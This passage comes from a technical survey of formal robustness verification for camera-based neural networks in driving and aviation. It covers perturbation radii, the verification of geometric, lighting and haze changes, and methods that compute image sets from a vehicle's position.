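
Other work criticises the shape of the norm ball. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways. Noise, motion blur and stronger colour left it recognisable, while the fourth change turned it into an image of another class. All four changes were the same size under the maximum norm, so no radius can admit the first three and exclude the fourth.

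Muthukumar and colleagues' alternative measures how far a change moves the image towards training images of other classes. This measure is an explicit formula, which weakens the claim that only pixel distance can be formalised. However, it depends on the training images and on having distinct classes, so it does not apply directly to a network that outputs a steering angle. They also used it to test networks with attacks, not to prove anything about them. They do agree with the 2023 paper that attackers can fool learned measures of similarity.

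Robustness to every pixel change within a norm ball can be too strong a requirement, even at a standard radius. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examines a popular maximum-norm benchmark of small photographs and finds that some attacks within the permitted radius produce images that no longer fit their original labels. Only three people took part in the human study, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

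### A small robot on a LEGO road

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) tried to prove local robustness for a network that guides a JetBot, a small robot with a camera and an Nvidia computer. They built a track for it from LEGO road plates at Maynooth University in Ireland. They took 385 images from various positions with the camera facing down at the track, and labelled each with the point at the centre of the path ahead. To make verification feasible, they shrank the images from 224 × 224 pixels in colour to 112 × 112 in greyscale.

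The network has 234,136 parameters and outputs the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the path's centre. Its first two layers look for local patterns, and each is followed by *max pooling*, which keeps only the largest of every four neighbouring values. Three ordinary layers come next, and the last ends in *tanh*, a smooth function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The property to prove was

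‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⟹ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)‖∞ ≤ δ,

where ∞ marks the maximum norm. If no pixel changes by more than ε, neither coordinate may move by more than δ.

Bukhari and colleagues trained one network on the labelled images alone and added the property to the training of a second. At each step of the second network's training, they searched the ball for the image that violated the property most and penalised the violation. In tests on images found by such searches, the second network satisfied the property far more often than the first.

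Proving the property was much harder:

- α,β-CROWN, the competition winner, was not suitable for a regression task without modification.
- DNNV, a common interface to several verifiers, needed outdated software, and only four of its verifiers would install.
- Two of those four, Reluplex and BaB, rejected the network because they did not support all of its operations. The researchers blame the max pooling and the tanh.
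- The third, nnenum, stopped with a generic error.
- The fourth, ERAN, returned "unknown" after five seconds.

Finally, the researchers used a MATLAB function that computes a range for each output. The table gives its results for one image, in pixels out of 112.

| ε | Coordinate | Normal training | Training with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Horizontal | 9 to 107 | 8 to 107 |
| 0.001 | Vertical | 19 to 97 | 15 to 97 |
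| 0.01 | Both | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 |

At the smaller radius, the horizontal range for the first network is 98 pixels wide. One end of that range is at least 49 pixels from the original estimate, so these bounds cannot prove a tolerance smaller than 49 pixels, which is nearly half the width of the image. At the larger radius, the range is the whole image, which adds no information because the tanh already limits the output to that range for every input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radii are only about 0.25 and 2.5 grey levels.

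Bukhari and colleagues read these ranges as a sign that the network is sensitive to changes in its input, but the ranges cannot show that. Their width may come from the verifier, as in the toy network with a true range of [2, 3] and a computed range of [0, 5]. The function used here, MathWorks' *estimateNetworkOutputBounds*, over-approximates, so its bounds may not be tight, according to its documentation. Showing that the output can move by 98 pixels would require finding two images in the ball whose outputs are that far apart. If the best search found a movement of 3 pixels, the true maximum would lie between 3 and 98.

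The same distinction may explain why the second training method did not help. It penalises bad images that a search can find, but it does not reduce the slack that builds up as bounds pass through the layers. Mangal and colleagues favour *certified training*, which usually includes the bound calculation in training so that the network learns weights that are easy to verify. The large gains in the clothing and traffic-sign experiment did come from search-based training, but those networks had a hidden layer of only 30 units and the researchers used a complete verifier.

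Some of the obstacles are now smaller. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists max pooling and tanh among the operations that α,β-CROWN supports. In 2026, MathWorks added a tighter method and a link to α,β-CROWN. The LEGO images are public, so anyone could now check how much of the 98 pixels came from loose bounds.

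### Where radii come from

Rounding provides one physical basis for choosing a radius. A camera with 256 grey levels rounds each value by up to half a level, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two different images from this camera differ by at least one level, 0.0039, in some pixel. A ball with a smaller radius around an unprocessed image therefore contains no other image that the camera could record. Shrinking an image can create values between the levels, so smaller radii can still be useful.

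More often, researchers choose a radius by convention or by experiment. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes its radii from ranges common in earlier verification work or tunes them to get useful results. For a taxiing network, it sets the output tolerance to 0.92, the network's typical error. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) scans radii from 0.001 to 0.4, then concentrates on the range where results change from proofs to counterexamples. That range suits solver comparisons because it contains the hardest queries, but it is not based on the behavior of any camera.

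An engineer can also calculate the largest radius at which the property holds, called the *robustness radius*. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual binary search. If the proof fails at 0.1, the next radius tested is 0.05, and if that succeeds, the next is 0.075. This calculation requires no assumption about the camera, but the engineer still needs such an assumption to judge whether the radius is large enough.

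The choice of perturbation affects conclusions about robustness, as an Airbus study shows. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) verified a network that sorts objects seen while taxiing into aircraft, vehicles, people and nothing. They represented noise as a maximum-norm ball with a radius of 0.05 to 0.2 (about 13 to 51 grey levels), and brightness changes as one constant added to every pixel. The network was considerably less vulnerable to brightness changes than to noise, which they found reassuring because outdoor light is hard to predict.

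Part of this result follows from the definitions. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 is one of the changes that a noise ball of radius 0.1 allows, so a network cannot be less robust to brightness than to noise of the same size. Elboher and colleagues list several sources of sensor noise but do not derive their radii from a measured noise level. The study therefore shows that the network is vulnerable to some pattern in the ball, which may look nothing like real camera noise.

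### From a camera's noise to a radius

A perturbation ball with a radius of three standard deviations of the camera noise can exclude practically every noisy version of an image. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and independent from pixel to pixel, with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels out of 255. The radius is then 6 levels, or 0.024 on a 0-to-1 scale, and each pixel stays within that limit 99.73% of the time. But a 112 × 112 image has 12,544 pixels, so on average 34 of them exceed the limit, and the chance that none does is about 2 in 10¹⁵.

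To contain 99.9% of frames, the radius must be about 5.4 standard deviations, which is 10.7 levels or 0.042. At 30 frames a second, one frame then falls outside about every half minute. A radius of 7.2 standard deviations, or 0.056, has a 99.9% chance of containing every frame for an hour. The 0.042 radius is 42 times the smaller radius in the Maynooth study, and at that smaller radius the computed range already covered most of the image.

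The ball is now large enough, but it contains far more than noise. A simple example is a network that multiplies each pixel by a weight of size *w*, positive for some pixels and negative for others, and adds up the results. Independent noise mostly cancels out, so the output varies with a standard deviation of 2 × √12,544 × *w* = 224*w*. In the worst image in the ball, every pixel changes by the full 10.7 levels, and all the changes push the output in the same direction. This moves the output by about 134,700*w*, or 600 standard deviations. A verifier has to rule out harm from this image, although noise will never produce it.

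A Euclidean ball fits this kind of noise better, because the noise's Euclidean length is almost constant at about 224 levels. A radius of 230 levels, or 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 1, contains nearly every frame, and the worst case for the same network falls to 115 standard deviations. The ball still allows changes unlike noise, such as a 10 × 10 patch that is 23 levels brighter. Euclidean balls are also harder to verify with existing tools. As of 2023, Mangal and colleagues knew of no post-training verification method that had achieved useful Euclidean results on robustly trained networks of the size used in the competition.

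The right place to measure noise is the image that the network receives. If the software shrinks the picture by averaging blocks of four pixels, independent noise falls by half, and the radius for 99.9% of frames falls from 0.042 to 0.021. Real noise also tends to grow with brightness, so a single radius is too wide in shadow and too narrow on sunlit concrete. Bound propagation accepts a different range for every pixel, so matching each pixel's radius to its brightness would not make verification harder.

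## Physical changes to a recorded image

Suppose a bump turns a car's camera one degree to the side. If the focal length is 500 pixels, objects near the centre of the picture move by 500 × tan 1°, or about 8.7 pixels, so a pixel beside a white line can change from tarmac to paint. If tarmac has the value 0.1 and paint 0.9, a maximum-norm ball around the original picture must have a radius of at least 0.8 to contain the new one. Any pixel that starts between 0.2 and 0.8 can then take every value from black to white. No useful network is robust on such a ball, because it contains almost every image.

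The images that a camera turn can produce depend on a single number, the angle. This is the main argument for defining perturbations by physical parameters. An engineer can measure the play in a camera mount and write the limit in degrees, but would find it much harder to set a pixel radius this way. A counterexample also has a known physical cause, such as a yaw of 0.7 degrees. The drawback is that a proof covers only the changes someone has written a formula for.

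### The general recipe

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Choose a parameter κ and its range, for example a yaw from 0 to 1 degree.
2. Write each pixel of the changed image as a function of κ.
3. Bound that function from below and above with straight lines.
4. Pass the lines to a verifier.

For a geometric change, step 2 works backwards. For each pixel (*u*, *v*) of the new image, the program finds the point T⁻¹(*u*, *v*) of the recorded image that moves there. This point usually falls between pixel centres, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, called *bilinear interpolation*. A point three tenths of the way from a pixel of 0.1 to its neighbour of 0.9 gets the value 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. If I stands for interpolation, the new pixel is

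G(κ) = I(T⁻¹(*u*, *v*)), where T depends on κ.

As κ grows, the source point moves across the recorded image and G can rise and fall several times. Bound propagation works much better on straight lines than on curves like this, which is the reason for step 3.

### Running the network on every version

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) did not use bounds in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*. Their tool, VeriVis, rounds coordinates to whole pixels, so a rotating image changes only when some pixel crosses into the next cell of the grid. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, at most 8,370 angles cover all rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction, and VeriVis runs the network on the image at each angle.

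Pei and colleagues tried this on four driving networks, three of them based on an Nvidia design, and required the output to change by no more than 0.1. One of the Nvidia-based networks violated this requirement on an average of 1,207 rotated versions of each photograph, and on about 36 of 200 brightness settings. Each violation is a specific image that anyone can inspect. The tool also works without access to the network's weights, so they could test commercial image-recognition services from Google and Amazon.

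The method depends on rounding, because with interpolation and unrounded pixel values, every angle gives a slightly different image and the list of images is infinite. Combining changes also multiplies the number of images. Nine sizes of blur, 200 brightness settings and 400 shifts make 720,000 versions of one photograph. Adding rotation for the largest of the driving networks, which takes images of 192 × 256 pixels, brings the total to about 77 billion. At the tool's best speed of 0.17 milliseconds per image, that would take five months.

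### Making sampled bounds sound

Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, computed linear bounds on pixel values that hold for every angle in a range. They illustrate their method, DeepG, with one pixel in an image of a handwritten digit, rotated by an angle φ between 0 and 0.785 radians (45 degrees). At the sampled angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line below these samples is 1.07 − 0.90φ, which passes through the first and last of them. This line is not a valid lower bound for the whole range, because at φ = 0 it gives 1.07 and a pixel's value cannot exceed 1.

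To repair the line, the program has to know how far it can rise above the true curve between samples. Let *e*(φ) be this excess, and let *L* be a *Lipschitz constant* for it, a number that its rate of change never exceeds. In an interval of width *h*, no angle is further than *h*/2 from the middle, so

*e*(φ) ≤ *e*(middle) + *Lh*/2

throughout the interval. If *L* were 2 per radian, cutting the range into 40 equal intervals would leave an uncertainty of less than 0.02. DeepG saves work by splitting only the intervals that could still contain the largest excess.

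In the example, the largest excess lies between 0.08 and 0.10. Lowering the line by 0.10 gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid lower bound at every angle, including unsampled ones. The upper line must be raised in the same way.

The argument fails if *L* is too small. A safe value is the greatest speed of the source point times the greatest difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, plus the slope of the line. In April 2026, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* corrected its code, which had left out the slope. Such a mistake gives no warning, since the verifier receives lines that may be wrong and can then prove something false.

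On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. The figure was 7.1% when each pixel had a fixed range instead of a pair of lines. Fixed ranges allow one pixel to take its value at 0 degrees while its neighbour takes its value at 30. The lines all depend on the same angle, which rules out most such mixtures, although each pixel can still vary freely between its two lines.

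### Two lines or shorter ranges

A single line on each side of a strongly bent curve bounds it loosely. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two lines on each side. At each angle, the bounds are the higher of the two lower lines and the lower of the two upper lines. For one small network and rotations of up to 10 degrees, this raised the certified share of 50 digits from 20% to 48%.

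The alternative is to cut the range of angles into short pieces, on which any curve is nearly straight. Batten and colleagues mostly avoided this because each piece needs its own run of the verifier. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) has since made short pieces quick to process with a tool called Super-DeepG, which replaces DeepG's step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. In a test on 100 digits, the network classified 98 correctly. Using pieces of 1 degree, Super-DeepG certified all 98 for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, in 0.40 seconds per image. DeepG took 211 seconds to do the same. The two-line method's published result on this task was 91 digits certified, at 28 seconds each.

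With 6-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified only 86 digits, so its advantage comes from the splitting. The tool handles only classifiers so far, and the researchers name runway detection as the next step.

Fixed ranges are still useful in training, where speed matters most. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier fast enough to run at every training step and were the first to verify a driving network against such changes. For a network that outputs a number, their training pushes both ends of the computed output range towards the original label. This suits a change in contrast but not a sideways shift, which changes the correct command. The verifier also does poorly on networks that were not trained for it. In the 2026 comparison, on one network for small colour photographs, it certified 23% of images, while Super-DeepG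 certified 65%.

### Turning the camera

Rotating a flat picture simulates a camera rolling about its viewing direction, but not one turning to the side (yaw), because perspective then stretches some parts of the picture more than others. A *homography* maps one camera view of a flat surface exactly to another, and the homography for a yaw angle ψ can be derived in a few lines.

Let *f* be the focal length in pixels and (*x*c, *y*c) the centre of the image. The X axis points right, the Y axis down and the Z axis forward.

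1. A simple camera shows the point (X, Y, Z) at *u* = *x*c + *f*X/Z and *v* = *y*c + *f*Y/Z. Read backwards, this means that the pixel (*u*, *v*) looks along the direction (*a*, *b*, 1), where *a* = (*u* − *x*c)/*f* and *b* = (*v* − *y*c)/*f*.
2. After a turn by ψ about the vertical axis, the same direction in the old camera's coordinates is (*a* cos ψ + sin ψ, *b*, cos ψ − *a* sin ψ).
3. Projecting this direction into the recorded image gives the source point:

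*u*₀ = *x*c + *f*(*a* cos ψ + sin ψ)/(cos ψ − *a* sin ψ)

*v*₀ = *y*c + *fb*/(cos ψ − *a* sin ψ)

At the centre of the image, *a* and *b* are zero and the source point lies *f* tan ψ to the side, which is the 8.7 pixels of the opening example. For a pixel 400 to the right of the centre and 200 below it, the source point lies 14.5 pixels to the right of that pixel and 2.9 below it. Because these displacements differ, shifting the whole picture by a fixed amount cannot reproduce both.

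The formulas also give the Lipschitz constant. Near the centre, the source point moves about 8.7 pixels per degree, and neighbouring pixels differ in value by at most 1, so a pixel's value changes by at most about 8.7 per degree. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.01 then takes about 440 equal intervals per degree of yaw, or more once the slope of the line is included.

The distance Z has dropped out, so the result holds for any scene as long as the camera only turns. If the camera also moves, near objects shift more than far ones, and the formula needs to know how far away everything is. A flat surface solves this, because its position fixes the distance at every pixel. The general homography is

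H = K(R − *tn*ᵀ/*d*)K⁻¹,

where K holds the focal length and image centre, R is the turn, *t* the movement, *n* the direction perpendicular to the surface and *d* the camera's distance from it. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, by researchers at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the company Safe Intelligence, works out this mapping and its rates of change for single turns and movements, then applies the two-line method.

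### Results for camera motion

The researchers used networks from the verification competition and took 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and a set of German traffic signs. The table gives the percentage of images for which they proved that the label stays correct over the whole range.

| Camera change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
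| Roll, 0 to 5 degrees | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5 degrees | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0 to 5 degrees | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forwards, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertically, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Roll and sideways movement score best. They amount to a rotation and a shear of the flat picture, simple distortions that the researchers say training often includes. Pitch and yaw, which involve true perspective, score worst. On MNIST, the share for yaw falls steadily from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and reaches zero at 10.

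Describing the images can take longer than verifying the network. For CIFAR-10, computing the lines took about 31 minutes on average, and the verifier then took 41 seconds. For the traffic signs, the lines took 5 minutes but the verifier took almost an hour and a half.

The case closest to aviation is a classifier for 32 × 32 runway photographs. It detects whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. The researchers trained it without a robustness objective, but included randomly rotated, shifted and slightly tilted pictures. In ordinary tests it missed 26 of 187 visible runways. Of the images it classified correctly, they certified 16% as robust to translations of 10 cm and 1% as robust to rotations of 1 degree.

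A turn of 1 degree is a slight change at this image size. If the camera in the opening example recorded pictures 1,000 pixels wide, shrinking them to 32 would reduce its focal length to 16 pixels, and the turn would move the runway by about a quarter of a pixel. The effect of a 10 cm translation depends on the camera's height, so a certified share for a translation means little without that height. When a level camera moves 10 cm sideways, ground that appears 16 rows below the horizon shifts by 1.6 pixels if the camera is 1 m up and by 0.03 pixels if it is 50 m up.

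### A failing network or a failing proof

As with the LEGO robot, a low certified share may be due to the verifier rather than the network. The verifier may have run out of time, or its counterexample may lie between the bounding lines but be a view the camera change cannot produce. Batten and colleagues report proofs and counterexamples separately, so both effects are visible. The table gives percentages of 50 digits, each with a 30-minute limit.

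| Network and change | Lines on each side | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, small shear | 1 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Two layers, small shear | 2 | 26 | 74 | 0 |
| Six layers, rotation to 15 degrees | 1 | 0 | 12 | 88 |
| Six layers, rotation to 15 degrees | 2 | 2 | 32 | 66 |
| Convolutional, rotation to 10 degrees | 1 | 20 | 2 | 78 |
| Convolutional, rotation to 10 degrees | 2 | 48 | 0 | 52 |

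Both rows for the two-layer network test the same network. The verifier produced counterexamples for 40 of the 50 digits with one line on each side, and for 37 with two. It proved the network robust on the other three, so their earlier counterexamples cannot have been sheared digits. Some of the remaining 37 might also disappear with tighter bounds. For the convolutional network, the problem is mostly time, since the verifier left half of the digits undecided and found no counterexamples.

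The researchers tested six changes to each of 100 traffic signs, and the verifier timed out on 178 of the 600 queries. For the other 70% or so, it evidently found an image within the bounds that changes the label, which is strong evidence of weakness but not proof for each sign. The researchers think the network is at fault, because it also lacks robustness to small pixel changes. For one of the larger CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier proved robustness to yaw in 6% of cases and timed out in 50%, so the true share of robust cases could be between 6% and 56%, or higher if some counterexamples were not real views.

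For the runway classifier, the study gives only the certified shares. Running the classifier on a hundred computed views between 0 and 1 degree would take little compute and help to interpret those shares, because any change of label would be a real failure under the camera model. Balunovic and colleagues ran such a test alongside their proofs, on digits that they slightly scaled, rotated and changed in brightness and contrast. They found no failure in 100 random versions of each digit, but could certify only 34% of the digits. Most of that gap may be due to the certification method, although random sampling can miss a narrow range of values that cause failures.

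Training also greatly affects the share of images that can be certified. With the same verifier and shifts of up to 2 pixels, Balunovic and colleagues certified 12% of digits after standard training and 77% after training that added shifted digits and pixel noise designed to cause errors. Training might therefore raise the runway classifier's 1%, but nobody yet knows by how much.

### Light, blur and haze

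Brightness and contrast need no geometry. Yang and colleagues use

*x*′ = min(1, max(0, (1 + α)*x* + β)),

where α changes the contrast and β the brightness. The limits at 0 and 1 matter because a camera cannot record anything whiter than white. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, concrete at 0.75 becomes 1.0, and so does paint at 0.9, so the runway markings vanish. A formula without the limits would keep a gap of 0.18 between them and leave the washed-out picture out of the proof.

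Between the limits, the pixel value is an exact linear function of α and β, which makes this one of the easiest changes to verify. It is a crude model of light, however, because it applies the same α and β to the whole image. It can represent a passing cloud or a different exposure, but not a shadow across the runway or the glare of a low sun. Testing only the brightest and darkest settings would not be enough, because when Pei and colleagues tried every brightness level on a photograph, the levels that caused errors followed no obvious pattern.

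Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, and its parameter is the size or shape of the area averaged. VeriVis averages over squares from 2 × 2 to 10 × 10 pixels, so nine runs of the network cover every size for one photograph. On average, the four driving networks failed on between one and four of the nine sizes. For one image classifier and one photograph, every square above a certain size caused an error, a much simpler pattern than for brightness.

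The width of a square is hard to relate to anything an engineer can measure, but motion blur is easier because the sensor adds up the light from all the views it passes through during the exposure. If the camera turns by κ in that time, the blurred pixel is the average of G over the angles from 0 to κ. A camera that turns at 30 degrees per second with an exposure of 10 milliseconds sweeps 0.3 degrees, or 2.6 pixels at a focal length of 500 pixels. Linear bounds on G over the turn also give bounds on the blurred pixel. If the line *ws* + *b* lies below G(*s*) at every angle *s* from 0 to κ, then *w*κ/2 + *b* lies below the blurred pixel.

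Haze mixes each pixel with the brightness A of the haze itself:

*x*′ = *τx* + (1 − *τ*)A,

where *τ* is the share of light that gets through. This looks like another change of contrast and brightness, but *τ* falls with distance. If haze halves the light every kilometre, a runway that begins 1 km away and ends 3 km away has *τ* = 0.5 at the near end and 0.125 at the far end. A difference of 0.8 between paint and tarmac shrinks to 0.4 and 0.1, so the far end fades first. A realistic model therefore needs the distance at each pixel, which a flat runway and a known camera position can supply.

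The fog in VeriVis is simpler. Pei and colleagues smoothed a ready-made fog pattern, laid it over the photograph and varied the amount of smoothing. They found hundreds of violations across three systems, including a driving network. The amount of smoothing does not correspond to a visibility in metres, so an engineer could not use their result to set a weather limit, or end the tested range at the point where a pilot would also lose sight of the runway.

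### Several changes at once

A network can pass at every yaw angle under normal brightness and at every brightness with zero yaw, yet fail when a small yaw is combined with dim light. Pei and colleagues found that combined changes caused more violations than the product of the numbers for the separate changes. The specification therefore has to let the parameters vary together.

The recipe also works for several parameters at once, with planes in place of lines. However, the number of verifier runs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Cutting one range into ten pieces takes ten runs, while cutting five ranges into ten pieces each takes 100,000. Methods that sample camera motions avoid this growth, but their certificates hold only with high probability.

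All the transformations so far treat the picture as one sheet. In traffic, the car ahead can move left while a sign grows larger. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, give each object its own transformation. They cut the scene into layers, each with a mask *m* that is 1 where the object covers a pixel and 0 where it does not. After moving each layer and its mask, they put the picture back together. With a background *y*₀ and two objects *y*₁ and *y*₂, the second in front, each pixel is

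*y* = *y*₀(1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) + *y*₁*m*₁(1 − *m*₂) + *y*₂*m*₂.

One of the paper's test cases is a swinging arm with two joints. The first half of the arm rotates about a fixed point. The second half rotates about a joint at the end of the first and moves with it, so two angles determine the whole image.

They bound the colours and the masks with lines before combining them, which can give tighter bounds than separate ranges. For example, suppose a white object (1.0) covers a fraction *m* of a pixel, between 40% and 60%, over a dark background (0.2). The true value is 0.2 + 0.8*m*, which lies between 0.52 and 0.68. Separate ranges for *m* and 1 − *m* give 0.48 to 0.72, because they allow the object and the background to each cover 60% of the pixel.

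Estornell and colleagues then pass the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion to find where the system can go next. Their examples are simple simulated scenes with cleanly separated objects. For a road scene, someone would have to draw the masks, decide which object is in front, and know what lies behind each one, because a moving object uncovers background that is missing from the original photograph.

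### What the geometry assumes

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* assumes a flat surface, an unobstructed view of it and known lens distortion. A runway or a traffic sign is flat enough, but its surroundings often are not. For example, if the camera moves 1 m sideways, a pole 50 m away should shift by 10 pixels at a focal length of 500 pixels. If the top of the pole appears in front of ground 200 m away, the flat-ground formula shifts the top by only 2.5 pixels, which bends the pole. The proof then covers images of a bent pole instead of the straight one the camera would record. Pure camera rotation does not cause this error because its formula does not depend on distance.

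Turning the camera also brings into view parts of the scene that the recorded image doesn't contain. With a focal length of 500 pixels and a picture 1,000 pixels wide, a yaw of 1 degree leaves about 17 empty columns at one side. The program has to fill them, and the method it uses can affect the result. For CIFAR-10 and yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, the researchers certified 34% of images when they filled the gap with black and 42% when they mirrored the picture at its edge. For the traffic signs, mirroring made no difference.

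Neither filling matches what a camera would record. A better solution is to crop the network's input from the middle of a wider photograph, which leaves real pixels on every side. Taxiing networks already discard part of each picture, and a margin of a few dozen columns would be enough for small turns.

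## Sets of images computed from the vehicle's position

An aircraft that drifts off the centreline passes through positions where nobody took a photograph. Methods that start from recorded images can prove something about the surroundings of each photograph, but not about the gaps between them. The alternative is to drop the recorded image and ask which images the camera could record from each position. If *s* is the vehicle's state (its position and heading) and *e* stands for everything else that affects the picture, such as light and dirt, the input set becomes

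X = {R(*s*, *e*): *s* ∈ S, *e* ∈ E},

where R turns a state and its surroundings into an image.

An engineer can specify S in metres and degrees, and every image comes with its ground truth. Each steering command leads to a new state, for which R supplies the next images, so a proof can cover many steps of the closed loop instead of one image. The difficulty now lies in R and E. Some researchers calculate R from the geometry of a drawn scene, and others train an image generator to imitate the camera.

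### A camera rewritten as a network

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models a landing aircraft's camera geometrically. The camera records only black and white pixels, and the runway consists of two edge lines, 40 m apart and 3,000 m long. Because the scene is so simple, Santa Cruz and Shoukry could write the whole camera as a ReLU network whose weights follow from the focal length and pixel size, with no training. They joined this network to the controller to get a single network that maps the aircraft's state to a command.

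Perspective makes this awkward. A camera divides by distance, and a ReLU network, which consists of straight pieces, cannot divide exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division with a change of coordinates. Instead of metres, they describe the aircraft's state by the points where the two ends of a runway edge appear in the picture, (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄). The network then only has to find the pixels that the line between these points crosses:

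1. A pixel gets the value 1 if the line crosses one of its four sides.
2. The line crosses the side from A to B if A and B lie on opposite sides of the line and the line's two ends lie on opposite sides of AB.
3. The sign of a formula shows on which side a point lies. The formulas are linear in ζ₁ to ζ₄ except for the term ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃, which enters the network as a fifth input.
4. Two numbers *a* and *b* have the same sign exactly when |*a* + *b*| = |*a*| + |*b*|. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, since |*a*| = max(*a*, 0) + max(−*a*, 0).

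This takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge, or about 17,400 per edge for a 16 × 16 pixel image, compared with 256 in the controller itself.

The division now appears in the equations of motion, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry handle separately. They split the space of new coordinates into 4,096 cubes. For each cube, they work backwards from the safety requirement to find how far the command can differ from the command at the cube's centre before a simplified model of the aircraft could reach the unsafe state. The verifier then checks that the joined network's command stays within this limit throughout the cube. This took 76 seconds per cube on average, so all 4,096 would take about three and a half days.

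The network passed, but the test was easy. The limit was 1.1 radians per second, which lets the commanded pitch rate be wrong by 63 degrees per second. The limit could be this loose because the aircraft only had to avoid one unsafe state, 200 m up with a pitch of one radian, for 20 steps of a tenth of a second. The experiment shows that a verifier can handle a camera and a controller joined together, but it is weak evidence about landing.

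The proof assumes a perfect camera and images that contain only two lines. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that their model leaves out image noise and that the computation required grows with the number of pixels. They defend the model by arguing that learned substitutes for the camera have only passed tests on samples, whereas their network reproduces the camera formula exactly.

### Positions that share one image

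A digital camera does not register very small movements, because the corner of an object can shift slightly and still fall in the same pixel. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, built a method on this fact. Their scenes consist of coloured triangles, as in computer graphics. Suppose a triangle has a corner at sideways position *x*₀ and depth *z*₀, and the camera is at *x* and *z*. The corner appears in pixel column *a* when

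*a* ≤ *l*(*x*₀ − *x*) / (*w*(*z* − *z*₀)) < *a* + 1,

where *l* is the focal length and *w* the width of a pixel. Multiplying through by *w*(*z* − *z*₀) leaves two conditions that are linear in *x* and *z*. The pixel rows give two more. The camera positions that meet the conditions for every corner form a solid with flat sides, and the image is identical from every point in it. Triangles that extend beyond the edge of the picture need extra conditions of the same kind.

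One run of the network gives the command for all of the infinitely many positions in such an *image-invariant region*. No verifier has to analyse the network, so its size and design hardly matter. The program splits the starting region into invariant regions, runs the network once for each, moves each region according to its command, checks the space it sweeps through for obstacles, and splits again. To limit the number of regions, a second version of the program groups those with the same command and moves them together. If a group hits an obstacle, the program traces the collision back to see whether any real starting point leads to it.

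The regions shrink quickly as scenes become more detailed. The camera has a 35 mm focal length and an image 49 pixels wide, with each pixel about half a millimetre across, so at a distance of 10 m one pixel covers about 15 cm. A corner at that distance moves to a new pixel column each time the camera moves 15 cm sideways. With 100 such corners, some corner changes column every 1.5 mm on average, and the same happens with rows when the camera moves up or down. One square centimetre of camera positions therefore yields about 60 different images.

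Habeeb and colleagues tested the method on a model of a road-following drone that chooses between left, straight on and right. The drone started in a 1 cm cube and had to fly 9.5 m without hitting anything. The grouped version took 3 minutes to prove this for a scene with 36 triangle edges and 28 minutes for one with 636. With 786 edges, it could not list all the images from the 1 cm cube and proved safety only for a quarter of that volume, in 16 minutes. The longest run took 45 minutes and found a collision.

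Two simplifications matter for the guarantee. The simulated camera always faces the same way, so a command to turn left moves the drone diagonally without turning its view. The drawing program also shifts each triangle's corners to the corners of their pixels before colouring the triangle. In a real camera, light from an edge would fall partly on one pixel and partly on the next, and with 256 brightness levels the image would change after much smaller movements.

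### A range of colours for each pixel

Because the number of distinct images grows so fast, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues stopped listing them in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*. They instead compute one *interval image* for a whole region of camera positions, which gives each pixel a range of red, green and blue values. This is like a maximum-norm ball in which the scene determines a separate radius for each pixel. A pixel in the middle of a wall keeps a single colour, while a pixel at the wall's edge may take any colour between those of the wall and the background.

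Nearer objects hide those behind them, so the program also computes a range of depths. In an example with a red triangle in front of a green one, one pixel shows the red triangle from every position, at a depth of 10 to 10.5. The green triangle is at a depth of 20 or more, so it cannot appear there, and the pixel stays purely red. At another pixel, the red triangle is visible from only some of the positions, so that pixel's range of colors must include red, green and the white background.

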